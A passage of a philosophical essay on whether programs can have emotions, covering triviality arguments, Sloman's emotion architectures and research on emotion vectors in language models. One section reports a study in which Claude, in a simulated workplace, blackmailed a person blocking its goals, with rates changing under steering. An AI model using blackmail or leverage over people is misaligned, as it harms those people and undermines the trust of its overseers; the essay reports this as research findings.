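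Adding inputs helps only partly, because an object with a dial and a record of all its inputs still implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

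So Chalmers describes a system's state as a list of components, each in its own region of the system, and adds the requirement that every component change as the rules specify for every combination of values. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), he estimates that a system with 1,000 components that can each take ten values must meet at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditions. The extended courier has only five components but must still meet about 10.5 billion conditions, one for each combination of values.

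The engineer checks one of these conditions when she sets the courier's fear to 0.10 and leaves the likelihood of loss at 0.5. Nobody could do that to the rock, because its "fear" and its "likelihood of loss" would both be labels for the state of the whole rock, so any change that affected one could affect the other. This is also a reason to prefer Sloman and Chrisley's network to atomic states, since it is much harder to find a network by relabelling something else.

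### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers admits that his account still allows some false cases. One is a system in which every component stores a record of every other component. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. No such system could exist for long, but Chalmers thinks a perfect account would also exclude it in principle.

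Chalmers also worries that requiring a separate region for each component may be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move values to wherever there is free space, so the courier robot's fear value might be in one part of the chip at noon and another part a minute later. It would be strange if the robot stopped having a fear value because the operating system had moved it. Chalmers suggests that we could loosen the condition, or that we could first describe the more complicated system that keeps track of where everything is and then show mathematically how the simpler one relates to it.

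Most defenders of computational theories of mind have also answered the triviality argument by adding conditions to the simple mapping account, as Schweizer observes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*. They disagree about which conditions to add. Jack Copeland, whose work Scheutz examines, points out that the computing in Searle's example happens elsewhere. To label the wall, someone has to record a computer running WordStar and then match the record to the wall. Copeland therefore rules out labels assigned after the fact and requires the right counterfactuals to hold.

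Scheutz thinks these two tests are not enough. He constructs a labelling for simple automata that he says passes the first. He doubts that we can insist on the second, because a real PC will also fail to meet its specification near a strong magnet. Chalmers allows for exceptions in extraordinary surroundings, which seems a fair answer about magnets. Scheutz concludes that we need a better theory of implementation, not that walls run word processors.

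Scheutz proposes alternatives to pairing states one by one. *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (Scheutz 1999) starts from the functions that physical theories attribute to a system. *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (Scheutz 2001) bases implementation on bisimulation, a relation from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step the other takes and can keep doing so from the states they reach. Scheutz says this blocks the unwanted cases, but he leaves it unclear what follows for functionalism, since systems with different causal structures can be bisimilar. This would matter for fear if a specification of it required separate internal states as well as matching steps.

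Others object to relying on counterfactuals at all. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends the claim that over a limited period every open system implements the particular sequence of states an automaton goes through, which is weaker than Putnam's claim. Chalmers mentions a related worry of Tim Maudlin's, that it seems implausible for a system's experience to change when we disable a part that is inactive at the time.

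Suppose the engineer deletes the courier robot's anger rule while the robot is backing away from a dog. The deletion changes what the robot would do if a pedestrian shoved it, but not what it is doing now. This may be a serious problem for a theory of conscious experience. It is less of a problem for a functional definition of fear, because functionalists already define fear partly by what it would cause, much as we call a vase in a padded box fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

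A system may also implement several complex automata at once. In *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Shagrir discusses cases in which these might belong to different minds. Chalmers accepts that a single computer could support two minds, and suggests ascribing mental states to a system together with a particular computation. The fear value in the courier's chip is no less real if the chip is also running other computations.

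Miłkowski (2011) thinks Chalmers's account also leaves out properties that matter in the study of cognition. One of them is timing, which Cao likewise counts as part of function.

### Storms that wet nobody

Even if the rock isn't running the courier program, one could still object that the courier only simulates fear. Searle often compares simulated minds to simulated weather. Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, mentions the standard examples of a model hurricane that gets no one wet and a model oven that cooks no turkey.

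Software states can still have effects outside the computer. A simulated storm can lead a forecaster to issue a warning that keeps real ships in harbour, though it can't have the effects that depend on actual wind and water. The courier robot's fear value makes its physical wheels turn, so the robot gets away from the dog.

The comparison is more troubling as an argument that no software state could be an emotion. Chalmers answers a similar argument about digestion. A stomach implements some computation, as every physical system does, but his desktop computer could run the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the process digestion. He claims that minds are different, because any system with the right causal organization would have one. Searle denies this, so the contrast between digestion and minds explains their disagreement but doesn't settle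 it.

Schwitzgebel shows that functionalists can accept part of Searle's point. He distinguishes three views:

- **Bare functionalism** is functionalism with nothing added. It may require particular concrete inputs and outputs.
- **Computational functionalism** adds that the right computational structure is enough, whatever the inputs and outputs are.
- **Digital computational functionalism** adds that the computation is digital.

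A bare functionalist can insist that a state isn't pain unless it tends to produce actual screaming, protest or avoidance. Schwitzgebel compares this to poison, which must tend to make people ill. A model of arsenic in a pharmacologist's computer has no such tendency.

The courier program controlling a robot has concrete inputs and outputs, so it can meet this demand. An AGIMUD character only moves between simulated rooms, so it might fail a strict version of the demand, though a computational functionalist would not consider that a problem.

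The objection is also stronger against some levels than others. The courier can literally avoid a dog, as Level 1 requires, but a simulated heart wouldn't give it the bodily changes that Level 5 requires.

### Being a cause and being fear

The engineer's test shows that the fear value is a real cause, since the value helps to produce the retreat, as Level 1 requires. Whether the value is fear is a separate question, because the test can't show that Level 1 describes fear well enough.

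Sloman gives an example of how easily a real process can be given a mental name. If introspection just means using information about one's own state, then a program introspects whenever it checks whether two stored values are equal. Nearly every program and every living organism would then be self-conscious. The check is a real event that affects what the program does next, but most designers mean something more demanding by "introspection". Sloman suggests it requires a part of the system that observes other parts as they run, describes what they are doing in fairly general terms, and keeps the descriptions for later use.

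The engineer could also run her test on the courier robot's battery reading. If she set the reading to 5% when the battery was full, the robot would abandon its delivery and head for the charger. The reading would be a real cause of the detour, but that alone wouldn't make the robot hungry.

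## Sloman's account of emotions as products of an architecture

Sloman thinks that hunger and fear involve far more than one stored number, even though the battery reading and the fear value both have real effects. On his view, emotion words refer to states that arise when several mechanisms in an architecture interact. An architecture consists of the mechanisms in a mind or program, what each does, and how they pass information to each other. A specification of fear would therefore have to describe a whole architecture, which might have no single part that one could label "fear".

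Sloman's method partly resembles Lewis's. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) compares concepts of mental states with "force" and "mass", which get much of their meaning from their relations to each other in a physical theory and change when the theory changes. Lewis would agree, but he takes his theory from platitudes that everyone knows. Sloman wants a theory of the underlying mechanisms, and he thinks the everyday word "emotion" is too confused to be useful in one.

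Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, says that once we have defined an emotion in terms of an architecture, it is a factual question whether a given creature has it:

x has emotion E ⟺ x has an architecture that can support E, and its components are in the states that produce E

The second condition distinguishes a frightened postman from a calm one, while the first excludes some creatures altogether. For example, Sloman thinks newborn babies may lack the architecture needed to feel humiliated when people laugh at their expressions. It can be hard to tell whether a creature has the required architecture, since infinitely many architectures could produce the same behaviour.

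### Why robots would have emotions

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, described emotions as complex processes in which, for instance, the violation of one motive disturbs what other motives have set going. With details that Sloman and his colleagues added later, their argument is roughly:

1. An intelligent robot in a fast-changing world has many motives, and new ones can arise at any time.
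2. It can think carefully about only a few things at once.
3. So it needs a mechanism that decides which new motives may interrupt its thinking.
4. This mechanism has to be fast, and it can't use up the careful thinking it is there to protect, so it relies on crude rules.
5. Crude rules sometimes let in a motive that the robot would do better to ignore.
6. So the robot can get into states in which one motive disrupts its pursuit of others, as happens in many of the states that people call emotional.

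The paper's conclusion is weaker than its title. Sloman says he and Croucher argued only that emotional states would be *possible* in such robots, and complains that many readers took them to mean that intelligence requires emotions.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that intelligence requires emotions, partly because some injuries to the frontal lobes damage both emotion and the ability to manage one's life. Sloman replies that both may depend on the same mechanisms for controlling attention. He compares emotions to thrashing, in which a computer running too many processes spends more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. A fault that limited the computer to one process at a time would end both thrashing and the benefits of running several processes. This would not show that a computer must thrash to work well, since adding memory reduces thrashing and improves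 performance.

### Three layers and three classes of emotion

H-CogAff, Sloman's proposed architecture for an adult human, has three layers, which he thinks evolved at different times. They all run at once, and none has complete control. The reactive layer responds directly to what it detects. The deliberative layer can represent things that aren't happening and work out what would follow from them. The third, which Sloman calls meta-management, monitors, evaluates and partly controls the system's own thinking.

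Each layer makes a further class of emotions possible:

| Layer | Class of emotion | Sloman's examples | A postman's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Primary | Being startled, being frozen with terror | A bark behind a gate makes him jump |
| Deliberative | Secondary | Apprehension, relief | He realizes that the dog in the next street may be loose |
| Meta-management | Tertiary | Infatuation, humiliation | That evening he can't follow a film because he keeps thinking about the dog |

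H-CogAff also has alarm mechanisms, which recognize a pattern, such as something large approaching fast, and redirect the whole system before slower processes finish. Because they have to be quick, they make mistakes, though they can learn.

Some animals may have only the reactive layer. That can be enough to build something as complex as a termite nest, which has air conditioning and nursery chambers. Sloman accepts that reactive mechanisms could in principle produce all human behaviour, but he thinks that storing all the necessary reactions would probably take a brain too large to fit into the physical universe. Listing every possible history of the courier's inputs in a table had the same problem.

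He admits that the threefold division is "somewhat superficial". For one thing, it doesn't cover how emotions develop over time, so it doesn't distinguish a flash of anger from months of brooding.

### Losing control of attention

In a tertiary emotion, a person partly loses control of their own attention. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, prefer an older name for this state, "perturbance", and explain it in terms of insistence and a filter. A motive's insistence is its power to interrupt. Fast mechanisms assign it by making a rough estimate of how important and urgent the motive is. The filter has a threshold that can rise and fall, and in the simplest version,

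a motive reaches deliberation ⟺ its insistence is above the filter's threshold

For example, a hungry creature under attack may not notice its wish to approach food, because the attack has raised the threshold.

Suppose a teacher is marking essays a month after her brother's death. One essay mentions the town where he lived, and she finds herself wanting to phone him. She decides to finish marking before she thinks about him. Two sentences later the wish returns, and she has to reread the paragraph. In Sloman's architecture, marking is a deliberative process, meta-management produces her decision to postpone the thought, and the wish is insistent enough to get past the filter anyway.

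Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) analysed grief in this way in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*. They attribute the intrusions to an "attachment structure", the collection of motives, plans and habits that someone builds up around a person they love. The structure doesn't disappear when the person dies, so it keeps producing highly insistent motives, and dismantling it takes a lot of thinking about the person. This helps explain why grief is so consuming and lasts so long. They present their architecture as an early step towards a better one, and don't claim that the human mind really has it.

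Beaudoin and colleagues apply the same idea to infatuation, in which the attachment structure is forming rather than breaking down. They quote a diarist who says that every thought returns to the same person, however hard she tries to direct it elsewhere.

Perturbance is a disposition. Someone is in this state if a motive *would* tend to disrupt their thinking even if they tried to prevent it. The teacher can therefore still be grieving during a swimming race, when she isn't thinking about her brother. This conflicts with Adolphs and Andler's list of features, on which emotions last from seconds to minutes. A specification with their time limit would exclude grief or count only its separate pangs.

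The definition also explains why Sloman thinks that only a creature with something like meta-management can have tertiary emotions. A creature can't lose control of its attention unless it had some control to begin with. In a *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, Lloyd describes puzzling over his reply while his one-year-old daughter played. He imagined losing someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. He counts this as a perturbance, but on the definition that Beaudoin and colleagues use, the interruption is one only if he would have found the feeling hard to set aside.

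### Shallow models and the courier

In 2001, Sloman complained that AI researchers were calling simple programs "emotional" or "sad". In a typical design, one component tests for the conditions in which an emotion is supposed to occur, sets a variable with a name like "frightened", and triggers the matching behaviour. He calls such models shallow because the relation between input and output is fairly simple. He compares them to a definition of salt based on how it looks and behaves in various tests, whereas a chemist would define salt within a theory of the structure of matter.

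Sloman objects to treating shallow models as plausible models of human or animal emotions, but not to using them to entertain people or teach programming. He wrote one himself, in which simulated robots can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and his students extend it as an exercise.

*Analysis of a model of emotions* discusses an emotion program named ACRES. It also suggests that emotions would probably arise incidentally while a program carries out some other task, since it is hard to imagine a program that does nothing except be emotional.

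The courier program does have another task, but it is otherwise a clear case of a shallow model, even with the second variable for worry. It lacks something different for each of Sloman's classes:

| Class | What the courier lacks | What a programmer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Slower processes for an alarm to override | Several processes running at once, and a fast alarm that can redirect them all |
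| Secondary | A way to represent events that haven't happened | A planner that can compare routes and foresee a dog on one of them |
| Tertiary | Competing motives, an interrupt filter, and control of its own attention | All three, with control that sometimes fails |

The courier comes closest to having primary emotions, since a dog makes it break off its delivery at once. The case for secondary emotions is weaker. The likelihood of loss concerns a possible future event, but the program can't use this number to work out what would happen if the robot took another street. Sloman reserves "deliberative" for systems that can consider and compare multi-step plans, and he has used "proto-deliberative" for those that merely let two options compete until one wins.

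To see what a tertiary state would involve, suppose the programmer adds all the mechanisms in the table. The robot is planning a detour round a closed bridge. Since its encounter with the dog, any dog-shaped object gives it a motive to inspect its parcel, with an insistence of 0.60, which is above the filter's threshold of 0.50. Such an object comes into view every five seconds, and each inspection keeps the planner busy for two seconds, so inspections take up 40% of the planner's time.

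The monitoring process detects that the last ten inspections found no damage, and it raises the threshold to keep further ones out. But the crude rules assign an insistence of only 0.58 to the motive to avoid a car. If the threshold reached 0.60, the robot would ignore cars as well as dog-shaped bushes. The monitor therefore stops raising the threshold at 0.57, and the inspections continue.

This is a small-scale loss of control over attention, and no variable in the program represents it. If the programmer deleted the monitor, the robot would make the same inspections and lose the same 40% of its planning time. But it would no longer be in a tertiary state, because nothing in it would be trying to control its attention. Its behaviour would differ only when weaker motives arose, which the monitor could have kept from taking its attention.

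### What was built

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, described a simulated domain, based on a nursemaid scenario, for testing an agent with motives of this kind. Wright and Sloman (1997), in *MINDER1*, reported a working agent with limited resources in a complex, changing simulated world. MINDER1 implements part of the architecture for handling motives and attention, and they showed that perturbance can emerge from the interactions of its components.

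They call the agent "protoemotional" and say that perturbant states are characteristic of many states that people call emotional. This modest claim supports the main idea, because it means a programmer can produce something like a tertiary emotion without writing an emotion component. Sloman points out that one genuine example is enough to confirm a theory about what is *possible*, and MINDER1 is such an example for perturbance. It doesn't show that human grief or infatuation works the same way, and Sloman considered even the full H-CogAff design too simple to take seriously as a model of a human mind.

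### Whether emotions are by-products

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, agree with much of Sloman's design but argue that emotion should be a component of it that coordinates the layers and guides learning. They cite experiments in which changing people's emotional states affected their memory, perception and attention. They also say that alarms and conflicts over resources don't explain well how positive feelings help people solve problems and learn.

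Alvarado and colleagues take Sloman to mean that emotions, as by-products, have no direct causal role in thought or behaviour. But a by-product can have effects, as thrashing does when it slows a computer down. Beaudoin and colleagues say that perturbance has no function of its own but matters a great deal, because whatever controls a creature's deliberation controls the creature. Evidence about positive feelings is harder for Sloman to accommodate, since cheerfulness that helps someone finish a crossword doesn't seem to be a disruption. He does accept that some emotions are useful, such as aggression in defence of a nest, and that people value others, such as the joy of discovery.

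Supporters have also given emotions a larger role than Sloman does. In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, Beaudoin quotes Margaret Boden, who praised the 1996 paper for its message that emotions are essential to any complex intelligent system because they control and schedule what it does. Sloman rejects a similar reading of his work.

An ordinary role functionalist can accept emotions that are by-products, because a role consists of causes and effects. But Lycan requires a state to have the *purpose* of playing its role. If grief is a side effect of mechanisms that exist for other reasons, it has no such purpose. Lycan would then have to deny that grief is an emotion or find a purpose for it. In another commentary on the grief paper, Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996) argue that grief may have such purposes. They object that Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin reduce its role to a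 need for cognitive reorganization and neglect other functions it may have in a person's emotions and motives.

### Simple fear and everyday words

Sloman counts terror as a primary emotion, which requires only a reactive layer with an alarm. This lets him say that mice can be afraid, which they probably could not be if fear required a filter and a monitor. But he then has to say how simple a frightened creature can be. He doubts that our ordinary concept of fear is definite enough to settle whether a fly escaping a hand is afraid, or a woodlouse that rolls into a ball when touched.

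Ortony, Norman and Revelle also describe three levels, which they call reactive, routine and reflective, but they assign emotions to them differently. They put simple fear at the routine level because they think it requires at least a minimal expectation, so on their scheme a creature with only reactive mechanisms doesn't have even simple fear. They reserve full-fledged emotions for the reflective level.

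Sloman's classes also don't match the everyday names of emotions. Fear can be primary, secondary or tertiary, as the postman's three experiences show, and perturbance includes states that few people would call emotions. Beaudoin and colleagues give the example of a tune that someone can't get out of their head, which may be highly insistent without being important or urgent. They dropped the name "tertiary emotion" partly because of this mismatch. They wanted researchers to study the state itself and stop arguing about what "emotion" ought to mean.

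An analytic functionalist could object that this changes the subject, because the question was whether the courier is *afraid* in the ordinary sense. Sloman would reply that the ordinary sense is not consistent enough to settle such questions. For example, people say that love is an emotion, but also that they love their families and aren't in an emotional state. He hopes that a good theory of architectures will let us distinguish many kinds of fear, much as chemists came to distinguish kinds of matter. This reply works better for "emotion" than for "fear", because people may disagree about whether love or surprise is an emotion, but they rarely disagree about whether someone running from a stampede is afraid.

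### Coarse and fine architectures

Sloman considers whether one notion of fear could apply to every architecture, and suggests that it could cover any state in which part of a system registers possible harm that the system needs to escape or stop. This notion is about as coarse as Level 1, and the courier satisfies it. Sloman warns that it would be misleading to treat such states in insects, rabbits and humans as one basic emotion because, unlike oxides, which all contain oxygen, these states need not share any mechanism.

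Describing the architecture gives a more demanding specification, but leaves open how much detail to include. Sloman's general scheme, CogAff, divides mechanisms into perception, central processing and action, and each of these into three layers. A program could fill the resulting nine categories with one short routine each. H-CogAff is much more detailed, with many different mechanisms in each category that all run at once and interact in complex ways. Sloman admits that researchers use "reactive" and "deliberative" in different senses and lack an agreed, neutral vocabulary for describing architectures.

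A detailed description of the architecture can be chauvinist too. Imagine a Martian who can think carefully about a thousand things at once. After her brother dies she weeps, stops eating and thinks about him constantly, but she has enough spare capacity that her other work never suffers. She doesn't need a filter, and she never loses control of her attention, so she doesn't have the tertiary emotion that Sloman and his colleagues identify in human grief. Yet it would be strange to conclude that she isn't grieving.

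A coarse description has the opposite fault of admitting systems that are too simple. Under such a description, the courier's monitor could be a counter that adds one after every inspection and raises the threshold when the count reaches ten. That would be enough for the robot to lose control of its attention in the example of the closed bridge, if a counter can control anything. Sloman could require the monitor to meet his standard for introspection, which requires general descriptions of the system's own processes. He would then have to say how general those descriptions must be and how much the robot must use them.

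## Emotion representations in language models as a test of grain

The courier's programmer decides how the monitor works and what to call each variable, but nobody makes these decisions for a large language model. Training adjusts the model until it predicts text well, and researchers then have to find out which internal states it uses. If one of these states works like fear, it does so because of training, not because a programmer labeled it "fear". Researchers can also change the state and see what happens, as the engineer did with the courier's fear value.

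A model's statements about its emotions are weaker evidence. The model learned from human writing, so it would probably produce sentences such as "I'm worried about you" whether or not anything inside it worked like worry. Block's principle about systems built to copy us is a reason to examine the model's inner workings instead.

### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a team at the AI company Anthropic, looked inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. When a model reads text, it turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers, called activations. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how the team used them. They collected short stories in which a character experiences a particular emotion, for 171 emotions, and recorded the activations as the model read them. The vector for fear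 is the difference between two averages:

fear vector = mean activation on fear stories − mean activation on stories about the other emotions

If the activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, subtracting an average of (4, 4) from an average of (5, 2) would give the vector (1, −2). Researchers can measure how far the activations point in this direction at any moment. They can also add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering.

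The main dimension along which the 171 vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The vectors also respond to what a text means. The team told the model that someone had taken Tylenol for back pain, and the activations moved along this dimension as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous. Only the number of milligrams changed, so the model must have used what it had learned about doses.

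*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar structure in two small models that anyone can download, with correlations with pleasantness of 0.76 and 0.83. Correlations with arousal, or how stirring an emotion is, were weaker (at most 0.45, against 0.66 for Claude) and depended on which model had written the stories. The study did no steering, so it shows how the vectors are arranged but not what they cause.

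Sofroniew and colleagues did test what the vectors cause. In one simulation, the model worked for a company and could use incriminating information to blackmail a person who stood in the way of its goals. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give the results:

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate", less "calm" | 72% |
| Less "desperate", more "calm" | 0% |

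Unpleasantness alone doesn't explain this, because adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both made blackmail rarer.

The drop from 22% to 0% under steering doesn't quite prove that desperation caused the original 22%, since steering can push a model into states it wouldn't otherwise enter. Williams mentions a study by Gilg and colleagues, who found that adding a particular direction in another model changed which tasks the model chose, but removing that direction left its ordinary choices essentially unchanged.

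Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", a term they use without claiming that it feels anything. They also found that the model has one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. It uses both sets for the Assistant (the character whose lines it writes in a chat), for the user, and for people in stories.

### How far the vectors get

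Level 1 requires a state that is caused by a threat and that causes avoidance. If an obstacle to the model's goals increases the activation of the "desperate" vector, and that activation leads to blackmail that removes the obstacle, the model meets Level 1 in the same loose sense as the smoke alarm with sprinklers.

Level 2 requires the state to depend on beliefs and goals. The Tylenol example suggests that the vectors depend on something like beliefs. The best evidence Williams describes for dependence on goals comes from Han and colleagues, who trained a small model to navigate a maze in which some tiles earned a reward and others a penalty. They found a direction in its activations that tracked success and failure in the maze and on unrelated mathematics problems.

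Level 2 also requires fear to affect at least one other emotion, which is harder to test than it sounds. Suppose the vector for fear is (1, 0) and the vector for anxiety is (0.8, 0.6). Adding one unit of fear immediately raises the reading for anxiety by

1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

Anxiety rises here because the fear and anxiety vectors overlap, not because fear caused it, just as walking north also takes you some distance north-east. To show that fear causes anxiety, researchers would have to add the fear vector, stop adding it, and find that the model's anxiety was still raised several sentences later.

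### The demand for reorganization

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross deny that Claude has functional emotions in any scientifically meaningful sense. They think the functions of emotions are to interpret situations and to reorganize how a creature deals with them. When a person is afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up, memory favours whatever is emotionally important, and the person is motivated to escape. These changes last for a while and then fade. Goldenberg and Gross regard them as part of fear, not its consequences. Their standard is close to Level 3 but adds speed and motivation.

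They consider the evidence mixed. Claude responds flexibly to context, but they think a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. Brain-imaging studies haven't found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, and the same emotion can involve different patterns in different people or on different occasions.

A role functionalist has little reason to accept this argument, because the variation in human brains is in what realizes fear, not in fear's causal role. The suspicion that the vector represents only the concept of fear is more serious, but whether the suspicion is correct depends on what the vector does, not on how consistent it is.

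Goldenberg and Gross find that Claude falls short on reorganization. They don't count its lack of a face, a body or conscious feelings against it. Their example of emotion without a single body is a group facing a shared threat. The group's attention narrows, it makes decisions faster, and these changes persist, although they are spread across many people.

This shows that their standard doesn't require a single biological body. But a frightened group is an imperfect comparison for software, because its members are usually frightened themselves. Putnam's ban on parts that have minds of their own would exclude the group for that reason. A language model has no frightened parts, so it would have to meet the standard without them.

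### Whether a fixed network rules it out

A forward pass is one run through a language model's network that produces the next word or part of a word. Goldenberg and Gross point out that every pass has the same structure. They say that nothing in the model narrows attention, speeds up particular processes or causes a lasting shift in how it weighs information.

However, a fixed structure can process information in different ways. The courier's chip has the same wiring whether the robot is retreating or not. Similarly, a language model uses a fixed formula to determine how much to draw on each earlier word, but the formula's results vary. The model computes a score for each word and turns the scores into shares:

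share of a word = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the words

Suppose "dog" and "parcel" have equal scores, so each gets 50% of the attention. If a fear vector raised the score for "dog" by 2, that word's share would rise to e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 88%. The network would be the same, but its attention, in this technical sense, would have narrowed toward "dog".

The nearest evidence on whether emotion vectors actually do this favours Goldenberg and Gross. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make models refuse requests. When they froze all the attention scores during steering, the vectors lost only 8.83% of their effectiveness. Steering had mainly changed what information the model took from earlier words, rather than which words it attended to. Fear vectors might work differently from refusal vectors, but it would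 be surprising if they worked mainly by changing attention.

It is less clear whether emotions affect how quickly a model decides. An emotion can't make one forward pass take fewer steps, but a model can write a lot or a little before it settles on an answer. According to Williams, when Han and colleagues steered models towards the "failure" end of their direction, the models kept interrupting their own reasoning to correct mistakes. This changed how the models reached decisions, though it resembles dithering more than a frightened person's quick reactions.

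The claim that there is no lasting shift now looks wrong for at least some models. As a model reads, it saves intermediate results in a cache, which it consults when it produces later words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used this to test whether an emotional state can have effects after it ends:

1. A model writes short descriptions of visits to two made-up places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", with no steering.
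2. The researchers run the same text through the model again. This time they add a pleasant or unpleasant vector while it processes the passages about one zone.
3. They switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

They measure the choice by

margin = log(probability of the steered zone) − log(probability of the other zone)

Equal probabilities give a margin of 0, while 60% against 40% gives about 0.41. In five of the seven models tested, pleasant steering raised the margin and unpleasant steering lowered it, and stronger steering had a larger effect. The words were identical in every condition, so the difference must have come from the cache. Most of the models could still repeat a passage about a zone word for word, which suggests that steering changed their evaluation of the zone rather than their memory of it.

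This is only part of what Level 3 requires. The experiment concerned pleasantness in general, not fear, and it didn't include Claude. But it shows that a network with a fixed structure can carry an emotional influence from one pass to many later ones.

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of one model from different stages of its training. The pleasant–unpleasant direction was present in the earliest version but had almost no effect on the model's choices. The effect appeared mainly when the developers trained the model on which of two answers people prefer. For a role functionalist, the direction therefore came closer to being a pleasant or unpleasant state during training, even though it hardly changed.

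### What is missing from pleasantness and unpleasantness

Williams, a philosopher, asks whether language models have states that do what pleasantness and unpleasantness do in people and animals, whether or not anything feels them. Besides the studies by Sofroniew and Han, he examines one by Ren and colleagues, who asked 56 models questions such as which of two conversations had made them happier. He thinks the three studies establish the easier parts of the role. They found states that have a positive and a negative side, come in degrees, and respond systematically to situations without anyone asking about them. He considers four other parts open:

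| Part of the role | What it involves | Evidence in the three studies |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Seeking pleasant states and escaping unpleasant ones | Models more often ended conversations of the kind they rated as unhappy, but the strength of the link varied greatly |
| Common currency | Using one scale to compare very different things | Choices were fairly consistent, but such a scale may only describe them, not produce them |
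| "Mineness" | Being in the state oneself, not just attributing it to someone | The same emotion vectors serve the Assistant, the user and fictional characters |
| Bias | Changing attention, memory, judgement and sensitivity to losses | None |

People avoid what hurts them, and they also take painkillers, which act on the pain itself. Williams proposes giving models buttons that change the state directly, and Berg and Kaiser ran a similar experiment on one model. They steered the model without telling it what the steering did and gave it a tool to remove the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering, 21% under weaker unpleasant steering, 4–5% under pleasant steering, and about 7% under steering with random vectors. But it didn't give itself pleasant steering significantly more often than when it had experienced no steering.

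This looks like an aversion to unpleasant states, with little attraction to pleasant ones. However, the model could read the gloomy text it had just written and may have been responding to that. Williams's version would avoid this problem by having the model choose before it writes anything.

There is also some new evidence on bias. Williams suggests steering models while they interpret ambiguous material, because people in a bad mood tend to interpret it negatively. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, did something close to this with a model that judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. Zhou extracted a fear vector from emotional scenes that showed no damaged buildings and then added it while the model judged 65 buildings. The published figures imply these results:

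| | No steering | Fear added |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe buildings identified | 10 of 37 | 28 of 37 |
| Other buildings wrongly called unsafe | 0 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| Ability to tell them apart (*d′*) | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Threshold for "unsafe" (*c*) | 1.35 | −0.16 |

The model called buildings unsafe on less evidence, much as a frightened person might, but it did not get better at detecting damage. Adding a happiness vector or a random vector of the same size had no significant effect. The test was small and used a single model, but the effect is the kind of change in processing that Goldenberg and Gross say is missing.

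### Preferences, judgements and roles

Even positive results would leave other explanations open. Williams says the states could be preferences, which direct a model towards certain outcomes without working like pleasure. They could also be judgements of value, such as the judgement that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000, or beliefs about how someone feels.

Another of Berg and Kaiser's experiments makes these explanations more plausible. They rewrote the descriptions so that a woman called Maya, rather than the model, visited the zones. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering during the model's own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models. In a related experiment, steering changed predictions about what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value attached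 to the zone, which can affect the choice whoever is choosing.

Similarly, a woman who hears that her neighbour was terrified in the park might walk elsewhere because she believes the park is dangerous, without being afraid herself. Level 1 can't distinguish her belief from fear, because both are caused by a threat and cause avoidance. A finer specification can if it includes fear's tendency to interrupt other activities, since her belief probably won't interrupt what she is doing.

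Williams's remaining alternative is that the model is role-playing. The vectors active when the Assistant expresses sadness are also active when a user asks the Assistant to play a sad character. Williams proposes steering a model towards different characters, such as a philosopher and an estate agent, to see whether its apparent pleasures change. If the philosopher shows more signs of enjoying abstract debate than the estate agent does, he would count this as evidence that the pleasure is part of an act.

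Some philosophers he discusses would disagree, because they think any mental states belong to the characters and not to the underlying model. It isn't clear that the model is like an actor. An actor who plays a frightened man knows that the stage is safe and may be looking forward to supper, and these other states limit what his pretended fear does. Researchers should be able to find such states in a model if it has them, and if it has none beyond the character's, a functionalist has less reason to call its fear pretended.

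### A deliberately small design

In *Synthetic emotions and consciousness*, Hermann Borotschnig starts from the other end and asks how little a program needs before its way of choosing actions deserves the label "emotion-like". His answer has eight components, which work together roughly as follows:

1. The program assigns its situation to a category, such as "threat approaching".
2. It compares its needs with their target levels, which produces an emotional state and a preference for some general policy, such as fleeing.
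3. It looks up similar past episodes and retrieves how they felt and what worked, but no details.
4. It combines both sources, chooses a policy, and turns it into a specific movement.
5. It evaluates the result and stores the new episode.

Suppose a courier built this way meets a dog and retrieves two earlier encounters, the first of which is more like the present one. In the first encounter, its preference for fleeing was 0.8 and things turned out well (+1). In the second, it was 0.4 and things turned out badly (−1). If their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, memory's contribution to fleeing is

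0.75 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−1) × 0.4 = 0.50

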